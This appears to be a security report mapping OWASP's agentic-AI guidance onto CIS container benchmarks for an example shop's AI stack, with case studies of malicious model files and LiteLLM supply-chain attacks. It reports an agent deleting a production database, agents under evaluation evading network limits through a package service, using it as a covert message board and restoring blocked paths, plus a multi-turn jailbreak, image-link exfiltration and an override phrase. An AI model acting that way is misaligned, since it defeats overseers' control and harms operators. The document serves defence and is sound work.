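OWASP released a separate list for agents in December 2025, about eight months before the new list for language-model applications. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, introduces ten risks and gives real incidents for most of them. The risk codes begin with ASI, for OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative.

An attacker may redirect an agent's goal (ASI01), or the agent may use a legitimate tool destructively (ASI02) or act with credentials beyond its intended scope (ASI03). Someone may also compromise a component that the agent loads while running (ASI04), or unexpected code may run (ASI05). The remaining risks are poisoned memory (ASI06), forged messages between agents (ASI07), failures that spread through automated systems (ASI08), people who approve harmful actions because the agent explains them convincingly (ASI09), and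 agents that act against their operators' interests (ASI10).

Containers help with some of these risks more than others. For ASI10, Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite an incident at Replit, a coding platform whose agent deleted a live database in 2025. The agent had access to that database, so stronger isolation from the host would not have prevented the deletion. For ASI05, they cite a flaw in AutoGPT, an early open-source agent, that let attackers run their own code. How far the damage from such an attack spreads depends on the container.

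OWASP treats ASI05 separately from tool misuse because hostile code can take over the container or the host, or install itself so that it survives a restart. OWASP gives seven guidelines for preventing this. Will Velida's *Preventing Unexpected Code Execution in AI Agents* quotes each guideline and compares it with Biotrackr, a chatbot he built to answer questions about his own health data. Biotrackr's twelve tools only read data, and it runs no generated code.

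OWASP asks developers to validate what the model produces and refers them to the mitigations for improper output handling, which it cites as number 5 in the 2025 list. Number 5 in the 2026 list is data and model poisoning, so the entry is easier to find by name. Biotrackr's tools accept a date from the model and reject anything else. Velida suggests testing this with a database command, a file path and a date followed by a fake instruction, all of which the tools would reject. This works because a date has a narrow format. A Python program is harder to check, but the shop can check its result, since a refund has to be a number between zero and the price of the order.

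An agent should not act directly on production systems, and software written with AI help should go through security evaluations and adversarial testing before release. Biotrackr's tool calls go through a gateway that checks credentials and limits their rate. The shop's gateway similarly looks up orders itself and gives the model only the result. That protection is weaker while the Python container can also connect to the database, because a script there could try to guess the password or exploit a flaw in the database software.

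OWASP wants production agents to ban eval, a function in Python and several other languages that runs text as code. It wants them to use safe interpreters instead, and to track which generated code derives from untrusted input. The shop's Python container in effect runs eval inside a container. Tracking adds little there, because the model writes its scripts after reading the customer's message, so every script derives from untrusted input. The container's limits have to make the interpreter safe.

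OWASP's guideline "Secure the execution environment" applies most directly to containers. Code should never run as root and should run in a sandboxed container with strict limits, including on network access. Developers should block packages with known vulnerabilities. Where possible, they should also confine the code to one working directory and log changes to critical files. OWASP also recommends sandboxes built for agent frameworks, such as mcp-run-python. Several of these points match CIS recommendations, but CIS provides an audit command, while OWASP doesn't define "strict", so a memory limit of either 256 megabytes or 64 gigabytes could pass.

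Velida's container runs as an ordinary user with 512 megabytes of memory and a quarter of a processor. Before each release, one scanner checks the image against practices from the CIS Docker Benchmark, and another blocks the release if it finds serious known vulnerabilities. Velida worked through the guidelines one at a time, but acknowledges that he could still tighten the container's outgoing connections, writable file system and Linux capabilities. The risk is modest for a read-only chatbot with one user, but in the shop's Python container the same settings would determine what a hostile script could do.

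Every session should have its own environment and permissions, and code should be checked before it runs. The shop already writes code in one container and runs it in another, but its gateway forwards every script unchecked. All customers also share one Python container, so one customer's script could leave a background process there that reads the order details in the next customer's script. Starting a fresh container for each conversation would prevent this. Velida found a smaller version of the problem in Biotrackr, where all sessions share a cache of tool results.

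*Require approval for elevated runs.* People should approve runs that need extra privileges, and developers should keep the list of what may run automatically under version control. In Biotrackr, adding a tool means changing the source code, which triggers a review. The shop can't have an employee approve every refund calculation, and it doesn't need to if the script has no privileges. It could require approval only for the step that pays the refund.

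OWASP calls for scanning code before it runs, monitoring it while it runs, watching for signs of prompt injection, and logging everything the model generates and executes. Velida proposes searching messages for phrases such as "ignore previous". That catches careless attackers, but others can evade it by rephrasing the instruction or writing it in another language. Logs are more dependable if the shop stores them outside the Python container, so that a hostile script can't edit them.

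### AISVS

OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* gives operators requirements that a tester can check. Operators of customer-facing AI should aim for Level 2. Chapter 4, on infrastructure, and chapter 9, on agents, matter most for containers. Chapter 6 covers the supply chain for models.

The released version 1.0 of AISVS has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, down from the more than 400 in 14 chapters that OWASP (2026) described in the abstract of a conference talk on 25 June 2026. An earlier text, still online on a translation site, is labelled "Version 1.0 (Working Draft)" on its title page, OWASP's *口絵* (2025), so two different documents are called version 1.0.

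The draft's appendix, OWASP's *AI Security Controls Inventory*, lists controls with their requirement numbers but not their levels. The table compares the controls that concern containers with the general CIS Benchmarks.

| Control in the draft | Draft number | Nearest CIS recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal permissions and Linux capabilities | 4.1.1 | Docker 5.4 |
| Seccomp, AppArmor or SELinux | 4.1.2 | Docker 5.2 and 5.22 |
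| Read-only root file system with restrictive mount options | 4.1.3 | Docker 5.13 |
| Detection of privilege escalation and container escape | 4.1.4 | None |
| Default-deny network rules with an allowlist | 4.3.1 | Kubernetes 5.3.2, in part |
| GPU memory isolation | 4.7.5 | None |
| A sandbox for tools and plugins | 9.3.1 | None |
| Limits per tool on processor, memory, disk, outgoing traffic and time | 9.3.2 | Docker 5.11, in part |

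The first three would add almost nothing to a system that already follows CIS, but the others go further. Escape detection means monitoring a running container for signs that a process has gained privileges or reached the host, and under 9.3.6 the system should also automatically quarantine the tool involved. A default-deny rule blocks a container from contacting anything until an operator allows it. GPU memory isolation divides a graphics processor between workloads, for example with Nvidia's MIG feature, which splits one chip into separate hardware partitions. The shop runs only one container on its GPU, so it would need this only if it began to share the chip.

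The draft's requirement 4.3.3 includes blocking access to the cloud metadata service, an internal address where a rented machine can fetch information about itself, often including temporary credentials for the cloud account. If the shop rents its host and leaves that address open, a script in the Python container may be able to collect those credentials. Requirements 4.5.1 and 4.5.2 cover sandboxing untrusted models and isolating them from the network, which would apply to the inference server whenever the shop tries out a model from an unfamiliar source.

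The final version keeps some of the draft, including the chapter on infrastructure. *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, a summary by Beard, a consultant at the assurance company LRQA, lists tool isolation among the requirements in the final version's chapter on agents, along with execution budgets, human approval for high-impact actions and a kill switch. Privacy and explainability, which were chapters 12 and 14 in the draft, no longer have their own chapters, and monitoring moved from chapter 13 to chapter 12.

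Numbers changed inside chapters too. The rule that agents' credentials must rotate was 9.4.4 in the draft and is 9.4.3 in the release. The draft version of the rule also covered rapid revocation of credentials, which the released requirement doesn't mention. In the draft, 9.4.3 required tamper-evident audit logs, so anyone who copies a draft number into an audit plan may test for the wrong requirement. OWASP recommends citing requirements with their version, as in v1.0-C9.4.3, which avoids this confusion.

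It is less clear whether OWASP kept the ordinary hardening controls on capabilities, seccomp and read-only file systems. The draft's preface limits AISVS to controls that address risks specific to AI and excludes requirements that OWASP's general standard for web applications already covers. A strict reading of that rule could justify removing these three controls while keeping GPU isolation and tool sandboxes. But the same draft contains all of them, so the rule alone doesn't prove that OWASP cut anything. Beard's summary mentions none of the three. Operators can take these settings from CIS, which describes them more exactly, and use AISVS for the controls that CIS lacks.

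### The AI Exchange

OWASP's AI Exchange is a free online guide to AI threats and the controls against them. Its chapter *Runtime conventional security threats* covers ordinary attacks that have unusual consequences when the target is an AI system.

An attacker who can write to a model's stored weights, for example, can change the model's behavior without altering any code. OWASP recommends access control, checksums and encryption. The shop could attach the storage that holds its weights as read-only, so that someone who breaks into the inference server can't alter them. Theft of the weights is a lesser concern because the shop's model is public, and OWASP considers that threat irrelevant for public models.

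A manipulated model can also leak private data by putting it into a web address and including that address in its answer as a link or an image. When the customer's browser loads the image, it sends the data to the attacker. The request comes from the customer's computer, so blocking the containers' outgoing traffic doesn't stop it. The gateway would have to remove unknown links and images from the model's answers.

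OWASP also separates a jailbreak from an *agent escape*. In a jailbreak, someone persuades the model to ignore its safety rules. In an agent escape, which is a broader idea than a container escape, the agent uses a tool or reaches a system outside its permitted scope. In one example, a user persuades a code-running agent over eight turns of conversation to try to list files it would have refused to touch at the start. The jailbreak succeeds, but the escape fails because the sandbox denies access outside one directory regardless of what the model decides.

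OWASP recommends giving each agent its own container, microVM (a small virtual machine with its own kernel) or sandbox enforced by the operating system. It should have separate namespaces, a seccomp, AppArmor or SELinux policy, and only the capabilities it needs. Outgoing traffic should be off by default, and the few permitted connections should pass through a proxy that logs them. Tool credentials should stay outside the sandbox, and the system should destroy temporary data when the task ends. This is the most complete description of an agent container in the OWASP documents discussed here, although it has no test procedure or levels.

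The shop's default setup meets the points about credentials and seccomp, but it fails on outgoing traffic, unneeded capabilities and the user namespace.

A list of permitted connections can also allow too much. OWASP cites an August 2026 postmortem by OpenAI, in which agents under evaluation used an internal package service, meant for downloading software, to reach the internet without permission. They also used it as a shared message board, and restored both paths after OpenAI tried to close them. If the shop let its Python container download packages from an internal server, it would need to check what that server can reach and whether scripts can write to it. Replacing the container would not remove anything a script had left on the server. OWASP acknowledges that blocking other routes can't stop an agent from sending data out through a service it has permission to use, and that a container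 escape makes the whole arrangement ineffective.

### The Docker Security Cheat Sheet, and one control in several versions

OWASP's Docker Security Cheat Sheet is a short set of numbered rules for Docker users in general and doesn't deal with AI. It tells them to keep Docker and the host up to date, keep the daemon's socket away from containers, choose a user other than root, drop capabilities, block new privileges and limit resources. Other rules cover seccomp and AppArmor, read-only file systems, image scanning, passwords and running Docker itself without root. Nearly all of this overlaps with the CIS Docker Benchmark. The cheat sheet often gives the command-line option to use, which suits an engineer setting up a first container, but unlike the benchmark it has no audit procedure for checking large numbers of containers.

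All of these documents include the read-only file system, in different wording. CIS titles item 5.13 "Ensure that the container's root filesystem is mounted as read only", and its audit command reads one true-or-false setting. The cheat sheet extends the rule to volumes, the storage attached to a container from outside. A container can pass the CIS check with a writable volume attached, so the shop could comply with 5.13 and still leave its model weights open to tampering.

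The AI Exchange calls for a "Read-only root with ephemeral writable layers discarded on termination". A Python container that runs all day with a writable temporary directory satisfies CIS, even if one customer's files are still there when the next customer's script runs. The AI Exchange's wording requires that directory to be discarded when the agent's task ends. The AISVS draft instead adds restrictive mount options, which limit what a process can do with files in writable locations.

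One command can cover the CIS, AI Exchange and draft AISVS versions, provided that the shop starts a new container for each conversation:

```
docker run --rm --read-only \
  --tmpfs /tmp:noexec,nosuid,size=64m \
  shop/python-runner
```

The `--read-only` option meets the CIS recommendation. The temporary directory exists only in memory, so it disappears when the container stops, and `--rm` deletes the container. The `noexec` option prevents a script from directly launching a program file it has saved in the directory. Python can still run a script saved there, so the shop also needs the limits on memory, processes and network access.

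## Which CIS settings do AI workloads break?

The shop's Python container can meet nearly every CIS setting because a refund calculation needs little from the machine. The inference server needs a GPU, a 60-gigabyte model file, a lot of memory and a fast way for its processes to exchange data. Serving guides often switch protections off to provide these, though in most cases this isn't necessary. An engineer who follows a standard guide violates 14 CIS recommendations, but only one, the rule against giving containers direct access to the host's devices, has no workaround.

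### The usual command, line by line

The shop serves its model with vLLM, an open-source inference server. The command below follows the one in vLLM's *Using Docker* but uses the shop's own names.

```
docker run --detach --name inference \
  --gpus all \
  --ipc=host \
  --publish 8000:8000 \
  --volume /srv/models:/root/.cache/huggingface \
  --env HF_TOKEN \
  vllm/vllm-openai:latest \
  --model example/shop-30b
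```

| Line | CIS Docker recommendation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `--gpus all` | 5.18, no direct access to host devices | Fail |
| `--ipc=host` | 5.17, no sharing of the host's IPC namespace | Fail |
| `--publish 8000:8000` | 5.8, no ports below 1024 | Pass |
| `--publish 8000:8000` | 5.9, only needed ports; 5.14, one host address | Fail (both) |
| `--volume ...` | 5.6, no sensitive host directories | Pass |
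| `--env HF_TOKEN` | None | Not checked |
| `vllm/vllm-openai:latest` | 4.1, a user other than root; 5.28, a pinned version | Fail (both) |
| Options the command leaves out | 5.4 capabilities, 5.11 memory, 5.12 processor share, 5.13 read-only file system, 5.26 new privileges, 5.27 health check, 5.29 process limit, 5.30 default network | Fail (all eight) |

This audit covers the 32 runtime recommendations and item 4.1. Three don't apply, because the SELinux item isn't relevant to the shop's Ubuntu host and the other two concern commands that an engineer might later run inside the container. Of the remaining 30, 16 pass and 14 fail, assuming the image has no health check of its own.

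Half of the failures have little to do with AI. Almost any container fails items 5.4, 5.9, 5.12, 5.14, 5.26, 5.28 and 5.30 if an engineer starts it with a short command, and small changes to the command fix these failures. For example, the shop can delete the `--publish` line, because the gateway can reach the inference server over Docker's internal network. Item 5.28 is easy to misread because its title calls for "the latest version" of an image, but in the entry CIS tells operators to pin versions and warns that the "latest" tag can still give a host an old copy.

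HF_TOKEN is a password for Hugging Face, the site vLLM downloads models from. The Docker Benchmark has no rule against passing it as an environment variable, but the Kubernetes Benchmark discourages this at Level 2. The shop doesn't need the token, because its model is public.

### Shared memory

vLLM uses PyTorch, the library that runs the model's calculations, and PyTorch's processes exchange data through shared memory. On Linux this is a file system named `/dev/shm` that exists only in the machine's ordinary memory. Docker limits it to 64 megabytes per container, according to Mikihands' *Essential Settings for AI/Data Workloads* (2025). When PyTorch's data-loading processes need more, they stop with the error "No space left on device", which can send an engineer looking for a full disk.

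The `--ipc=host` option removes the error by letting the container use the host's `/dev/shm`, which can usually grow to half of the machine's memory. It also breaks item 5.17 because it puts the container in the host's IPC (inter-process communication) namespace.

The safer fix is `--shm-size`, which enlarges the container's private shared memory and leaves the namespaces separate. NVIDIA's guide to its PyTorch container offers both options, listing `--ipc=host` first. vLLM also accepts either, but describes both as giving the container access to the host's shared memory. That wording obscures the difference, because `--shm-size` uses the host's physical memory without exposing what other programs have stored there. In *Shm error in docker*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, a user advised to try `--ipc=host` replied that their company forbids it for security reasons.

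Choosing a size for `/dev/shm` is harder. The examples in vLLM's *Using Kubernetes* allow 2 gigabytes for NVIDIA GPUs and 8 for AMD GPUs, both for a model with 7 billion weights. In *What should be /dev/shm size for larger models*, a user on vLLM's forum reported that models with 20 billion weights or more crashed at 8 gigabytes and started at 16, even on a single GPU. That is one person's experience, but it makes 16 gigabytes a reasonable first try for the shop's model, which has 30 billion weights. Setting a generous limit does little harm because it reserves no memory in advance.

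Some systems split the parallel processes across several containers, and a private `/dev/shm` in each would stop those processes from sharing memory. In edition 1.8.0, CIS advises letting these containers share one container's IPC namespace instead of the host's, according to Tenable's *5.17 Ensure that the host's IPC namespace is not shared*. An attacker who breaks into any of them can then reach the group's shared memory, but not the host's. If a vendor supports only host IPC, the operator should allow it only on a machine that runs nothing else of value.

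### GPU devices

Item 5.18 is the only recommendation the inference server can't meet, because the model needs the GPU. CIS allows for necessary devices and suggests giving a container only the read, write or create permissions it needs on device files. That helps little here, since a program needs both read and write access to use a GPU.

The shop can replace `--gpus all` with `--gpus device=0`. This changes nothing while the host has one GPU, but it keeps the container from getting a second one added later. A flaw in the GPU driver could still give an attacker the whole host, including the gateway and its database password.

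CIS's audit command also misses GPU access granted with `--gpus`. It reads `HostConfig.Devices`, but Docker records a `--gpus` request in `HostConfig.DeviceRequests`, so the command prints an empty list, which counts as a pass. vLLM's example for AMD GPUs names the device files with `--device`, so it fails the same check although it grants similar access. An auditor should read both fields.

The other conflicts also depend on who made the GPU. vLLM's AMD example turns off the seccomp filter, which fails item 5.22, and adds SYS_PTRACE, a capability that lets a process inspect and control others. Its Intel example uses privileged mode and the host's network, which fails items 5.5 and 5.10. vLLM's main examples for all three makers' GPUs use `--ipc=host`. vLLM doesn't explain why the AMD and Intel containers need the extra access, so an operator should first try starting the server without these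 options and add back only the ones it fails without.

### Root and the model folder

vLLM's image for NVIDIA GPUs runs as root by default, which vLLM attributes to backward compatibility. Versions 0.4.1 and 0.4.2 did need root, because they loaded a library from root's home directory. Current images include an ordinary user, number 2000, and `--user 2000:0` selects it. The second number is the group, which is still root's, and vLLM doesn't officially support users outside that group because they may be unable to write to its cache. The server can therefore still change any file that the container can reach and that root's group may write to, so the shop should attach as few host folders as possible.

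Running as an ordinary user matters more for GPU containers than for others, because user namespaces may not be available as a second line of defence. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its GPU Operator, a Kubernetes add-on that installs GPU software on machines, list pods with their own user namespace as unsupported. In such a pod, an NVIDIA setup program would run as the remapped user. *GPU Operators*, a guide from the Kubernetes distribution RKE2, covers three release lines of the Operator from v25.10 to v26.7, so administrators should check the notes for the one they use.

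vLLM downloads model weights when it starts, so its example gives the server a writable folder that survives restarts. An attacker who breaks into the server can replace the weights there, and the server will load the altered model when it next restarts. A CIS check wouldn't detect this, because item 5.13 covers only the container's own file system.

The fix is to separate downloading from serving. AMD's *Example* for running the Kimi-K3 model on Kubernetes uses one job to download the weights to a storage volume and then starts vLLM. The shop can do the same with a short-lived container that has internet access and a writable folder but no GPU and no connection to the gateway. The inference server then mounts the folder as read-only. This prevents later tampering but doesn't protect against a file that was already malicious when downloaded.

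vLLM also writes temporary and compiled files, so item 5.13 needs writable space in memory at `/tmp` and in user 2000's home directory, `/home/vllm`. A hostile script could use that space, but it disappears when the container stops.

### Memory, processes and health checks

The inference server would exceed CIS's example memory limit of 256 megabytes during start-up and be killed. A limit that suits one model can also be too low for another. vLLM's Kubernetes example sets a limit of 20 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion weights, which take up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, but the shop's weights take up 60 gigabytes.

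The amount of memory the server needs depends on how it loads the file. Some loaders read the whole file into memory before copying it to the GPU, and the kernel kills them if the limit is below 60 gigabytes. Others map the file, so the kernel can discard parts the server has already copied, and a lower limit may work. Shared memory and the temporary folders also count towards the limit. The shop should run the server on a test machine without a limit, record its highest memory use, and set the limit somewhat above that. With 16 gigabytes of shared memory, a limit of 96 gigabytes on a host with 128 would leave room for a loader that reads the whole file and still keep 32 gigabytes for the other containers. If the shop exempted the server from the limit, a memory leak in the server could also stop the gateway.

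CIS's example process limit of 100 may also be too low for PyTorch on a large machine. Linux counts every thread toward the limit, and PyTorch can start one per processor core in each of several processes. A limit of 4,096 would still stop a fork bomb.

Health checks can prevent a large model from starting. vLLM's Kubernetes example waits 60 seconds before its first check and then checks every 10 seconds. By default, Kubernetes restarts a container after three failures in a row, so the server has about 80 seconds to get ready. Reading 60 gigabytes in that time would require a disk speed of 750 megabytes a second, and vLLM still has to prepare the model afterwards. vLLM recommends measuring the start-up time without checks and then raising the number of failures that Kubernetes tolerates. Docker only marks a container as unhealthy when its checks fail and doesn't restart it, so the shop can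 meet item 5.27 with little risk by allowing a long start-up time.

### Kubernetes and the components that install drivers

If the shop moves to Kubernetes, vLLM's example for NVIDIA GPUs solves two of these conflicts by limiting memory and giving the pod its own fixed-size shared memory. But the container still runs as root with a writable model folder. The example also includes `--trust-remote-code`, which lets vLLM run Python code supplied with a model. No CIS container recommendation covers this option.

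For the label on each namespace that has user workloads, Tenable's *Minimize the admission of privileged containers* suggests Kubernetes' "restricted" standard. The API server would then refuse vLLM's NVIDIA example, because the example doesn't set the protections that the standard requires. These lines in the container's definition supply them:

```
securityContext:
  runAsNonRoot: true
  runAsUser: 2000
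  runAsGroup: 0
  allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
  readOnlyRootFilesystem: true
  capabilities:
    drop: ["ALL"]
  seccompProfile:
    type: RuntimeDefault
```

The "restricted" standard doesn't require the read-only file system. Alibaba Cloud's *Best practices for securing containerized AI applications* recommends it and suggests using Gatekeeper, a separate policy tool, to reject pods without it. Like CIS, it recommends withholding the pod's Kubernetes credential, which the inference server doesn't need. vLLM's AMD example needs bigger changes because it shares the host's network and IPC namespaces and turns seccomp off. Sharing the IPC namespace looks unnecessary, since the example also gives the pod 8 gigabytes of its own shared memory.

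The GPU Operator's containers can't meet the standard. According to NVIDIA's *Security Considerations*, the ones that install the driver and container toolkit run in privileged mode and share the host's process and IPC namespaces. They need this access to reach the host's files and devices, restart system services, and load driver code into the kernel.

CIS allows such exceptions under a separate policy, so the Operator should have its own namespace, which NVIDIA advises opening only to cluster administrators. The shop's own pods stay in a "restricted" namespace. The shop could also avoid the driver container by installing the driver in the operating system of its GPU machines before they join the cluster. An attacker could still gain control of every GPU machine by stealing an administrator's credentials or tampering with the Operator's images.

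Neither arrangement separates pods on the same machine any better. NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation* warns that ordinary container isolation may be weaker than the isolation between virtual machines, and advises cloud providers to give each worker machine to only one customer. The shop has no outside tenants, but for the same reason it could move the gateway, with its database password, to another machine. A break-in through the GPU driver would then not directly expose the password.

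### Recording an exception

In the entry on low-numbered ports, CIS tells operators to mark justified cases as exceptions, and leaves the format to them. A useful record gives the reason for the exception and the risk that remains, so that a later auditor can judge whether it still makes sense. For the shop's GPU, it could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | CIS Docker Benchmark 1.8.0, item 5.18, Level 1 |
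| Container | `inference` on host `shop-gpu-1` |
| Finding | The container can use one NVIDIA GPU. CIS's audit command prints an empty list; `DeviceRequests` shows the GPU. |
| Reason | The model is too slow for live chat without a GPU. |
| Limits in place | Ordinary user, no capabilities, read-only file system and model folder, no internet access |
| Remaining risk | A flaw in the GPU driver could expose the host and the gateway's database password. |
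| Owner and review | Head of engineering; 5 March 2027, or at the next driver security update |

Published audits often give less detail. Google Cloud's *CIS Kubernetes Benchmark* gives results for a version of Google's software that customers run in isolated data centres. Of 59 checks on the control plane, 44 passed, 9 produced warnings and 6 failed. The document lists the level and result of each check but doesn't explain the failures, so a customer can't tell which ones Google deliberately accepted. It also gives the benchmark's version as 0.10.4, which looks like a release number for the scanner kube-bench, not a CIS edition. The results describe a general platform, so they can't be used to estimate how often AI images fail.

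Auditors also need to record false failures. In the Docker daemon's settings, operators can block new privileges for all containers, but CIS notes that its command for item 5.26 still prints an empty value, as if the protection were missing.

### The corrected command

The shop first creates a network with no route to the internet, and also connects the gateway to it.

```
docker network create --internal shop-inference

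docker run --detach --name inference \
  --gpus device=0 \
  --shm-size 16g \
  --network shop-inference \
  --volume /srv/models/shop-30b:/models/shop-30b:ro \
  --user 2000:0 \
  --read-only \
  --tmpfs /tmp:size=2g \
  --tmpfs /home/vllm:exec,uid=2000,gid=0,size=4g \
  --memory 96g --cpu-shares 2048 --pids-limit 4096 \
  --cap-drop ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --health-cmd "curl -f http://localhost:8000/health" \
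  --health-start-period 15m \
  --restart on-failure:5 \
  vllm/vllm-openai:<version>@sha256:<digest> \
  --model /models/shop-30b
```

The digest in the image name is a checksum, so Docker will refuse an image with different contents. The home directory allows programs to run (`exec`) because vLLM may compile code there at startup. The `--internal` option goes beyond what CIS requires. The sizes are starting points that the shop would have to test with its own model.

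The counts below are a worked illustration based on reading the two commands against the benchmark, not on a scan of a running machine.

| Failed recommendations, out of 30 that apply | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Need special handling for a GPU or a large model (4.1, 5.11, 5.13, 5.17, 5.18, 5.27, 5.29) | 7 | 1 |
| Fail for almost any container started with a short command (5.4, 5.9, 5.12, 5.14, 5.26, 5.28, 5.30) | 7 | 0 |
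| Total | 14 | 1 |

The remaining failure is item 5.18. A scanner that relies on CIS's audit command would report no failures, so the shop has to add the GPU exception to its report by hand.

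## Do the rules catch malicious model files and exposed AI servers?

The corrected command for the shop's inference server limits what hostile code can do once it runs there. With AI software, attackers mostly get code in when an operator loads a malicious model or package, or when a server without a login accepts their commands. CIS and OWASP both have rules that help with malicious files and packages. For servers without a login, the CIS rules protect Docker and Kubernetes themselves but largely leave the AI software running on them to its operator.

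### How loading a model can run code

Python's standard format for saving an object to a file is called pickle. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding the object, and Python carries them out in order when it loads the file. One instruction looks up a function by name, and another calls it with arguments stored in the file. An honest model file uses them to build tensors, the arrays of numbers that hold a model's weights. The format doesn't restrict the choice of function, so a dishonest file can call almost any function installed on the machine. This harmless example prints a line:

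```
import pickle

class Weights:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return (print, ("this ran during loading",))

data = pickle.dumps(Weights())
pickle.loads(data)
```

The last line only loads the data, but Python prints the message anyway. If an attacker substitutes a function that runs shell commands, the file can start any program with the permissions of the process that loads it. An attacker can also add such instructions to a genuine model file, and the server will still start and answer questions as before.

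PyTorch used pickle for weights for years, and many files ending in `.bin` or `.pt` still use it. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch by default accepts only tensors and a few simple types from these files. But a program can turn that restriction off, and in earlier versions a flaw in the restricted mode let a crafted file run code. Some scanners search pickle files for calls to dangerous functions, but an attacker can look for one that the scanner doesn't list.

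A format that holds only tensors removes the instructions altogether. The most common one, safetensors, starts with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header is a plain list of the tensors, and an entry looks like this:

```
"layer.0.weight": {"dtype": "F16", "shape": [4096, 4096],
                   "data_offsets": [0, 33554432]}
```

Everything after the header is numbers. This entry describes 4,096 × 4,096 weights of two bytes each, which take up 33,554,432 bytes. The loader checks that the sizes agree and copies the bytes into memory. It never looks up or calls a function named in the file, so an attacker would need a bug in the loader to run code.

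A model's repository can contain dangerous files even if its weights are safe. Some repositories include Python files that define a new kind of model, and vLLM runs them if an operator sets the `--trust-remote-code` option. In 2024, a Python package for running models in GGUF, another popular format, turned out to execute code hidden in a model's chat template, the short text program that arranges a conversation for the model. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, a chapter of the AI Exchange, therefore advises operators to verify everything a model needs to run, including its configuration, vocabulary and inference code.

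The shop can add `--load-format safetensors` to its vLLM command, because by default vLLM tries that format first but can fall back to PyTorch files. It should also omit `--trust-remote-code`. If a model exists only as a pickle file, an engineer can convert it in a throwaway container with no network access and keep only the converted weights.

### A fake OpenAI model

Attackers don't always use pickle. On 7 May 2026, researchers at the AI security company HiddenLayer found malware in a Hugging Face repository named Open-OSS/privacy-filter. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the attackers had copied the description of a real OpenAI model almost word for word, but changed the instructions to tell users to download the repository and run `start.bat` on Windows or `loader.py` on other systems.

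The loader first printed fake training output. A function named `_verify_checksum_integrity` then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and passed it to PowerShell, the Windows command line. Further stages installed a program that collected browser passwords, session cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. Because the command was stored outside the repository, the attackers could replace it without changing the repository's checksum.

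The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names that fit two automatic patterns. The download count is therefore not a reliable count of victims, and popularity is a poor reason to trust a model.

On Linux the PowerShell step failed silently, so the malware would have done nothing in the shop's containers. A Linux version would have needed only small changes to the loader. The more likely victim is an engineer who tries out a model on a Windows laptop, and neither CIS container benchmark covers those laptops.

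### Two malicious releases of LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that sends requests to many companies' models through one interface. The shop might add it to its web gateway to pass difficult questions to a commercial model. A LiteLLM server holds the keys for every model provider it uses, which makes it attractive to thieves. Attackers put malware into LiteLLM's official releases twice in 2026.

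In March, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. One installed a Python startup file, so the malware ran whenever Python started, even in programs that never used LiteLLM. According to ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, the malware collected cloud credentials and Kubernetes secrets, then tried to start a privileged pod on every machine in the cluster.

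PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked the malicious versions of LiteLLM. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installations a minute, or some 258,000 in that time. PyPI concludes that 40 to 50 per cent of installations took whatever version was newest. LiteLLM's *Security Update* says that its official Docker image was not affected because it pinned its dependencies to fixed versions.

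The attackers had got in through Trivy, the scanner that some operators use to check CIS compliance. LiteLLM ran Trivy as a security step in its release process, and a compromised version of Trivy exposed the token for publishing packages.

LiteLLM then tightened its process by signing its images, making image tags unchangeable and allowing only an account tied to one office laptop to publish, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. On 21 October it still "built, signed and published" a malicious version 1.107.0 (LiteLLM, 2026). Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the PyPI package was available for 1 hour and 44 minutes. Docker images with the tags `latest`, `main-latest`, `main-stable` and `v1.107.0` contained the malware for 2 hours and 34 minutes. The security company Wiz put the package's downloads at about 49,000, according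 to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026).

The root cause was a master key for an experimental agent platform, which somebody at LiteLLM committed to a public repository on 27 May. The team noticed and marked the key for revocation, but never revoked it. On 10 October the attacker used it to get into the platform and found a GitHub token belonging to an owner of the organisation. In the week of the malicious release, LiteLLM had also relaxed the laptop rule so that any two engineers could approve a release, and by then the attacker had stolen two engineers' tokens.

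The leaked key was 136 days old when the attacker used it. Replacing credentials every month would have made it useless, but AISVS allows replacing them once a year, which would not have stopped the attack. This lesson applies to LiteLLM rather than its users, who had no practical way to check how often it replaced its credentials.

### What an operator's rules would have stopped

CIS tells operators to use trusted base images, scan images often, install only verified packages and validate signatures. These rules cover what goes into an image, so they miss model weights added later. OWASP's supply-chain risk includes model files. The AISVS draft's supply-chain chapter includes tests for a signed record of the model's origin, a scan before import, approved download sources and fixed digests instead of movable tags.

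The table applies the main rules to the three cases. It assumes an operator who met the rule before the attack.

| Rule | Fake OpenAI model, May | LiteLLM package, March | LiteLLM image, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted base image (CIS) | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | No help: the image came from the official source |
| Image scan (CIS) | Doesn't see the repository | Probably too late | Probably too late |
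| Pinned image version (CIS) | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Stops it if the pin is to an older version |
| Signature check (CIS, OWASP) | Works only if the operator checks who signed | No help: LiteLLM had not yet adopted verified publishing | No help: LiteLLM's own process signed the malware |
| Recorded checksum (OWASP) | No help at first download | Stops it | Stops it |
| Approved sources (AISVS draft) | Stops it | No help | No help |
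| Allowlist for outgoing traffic (AISVS draft) | Blocks the fetched command, if run in a container | Limits the theft | Limits the theft |

Image scanners mostly compare installed software with lists of known flaws and known malware. In March, PyPI received the first report of the malicious versions 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, so no list could have included them before then. Frequent scanning is still useful afterwards for finding which images contain them.

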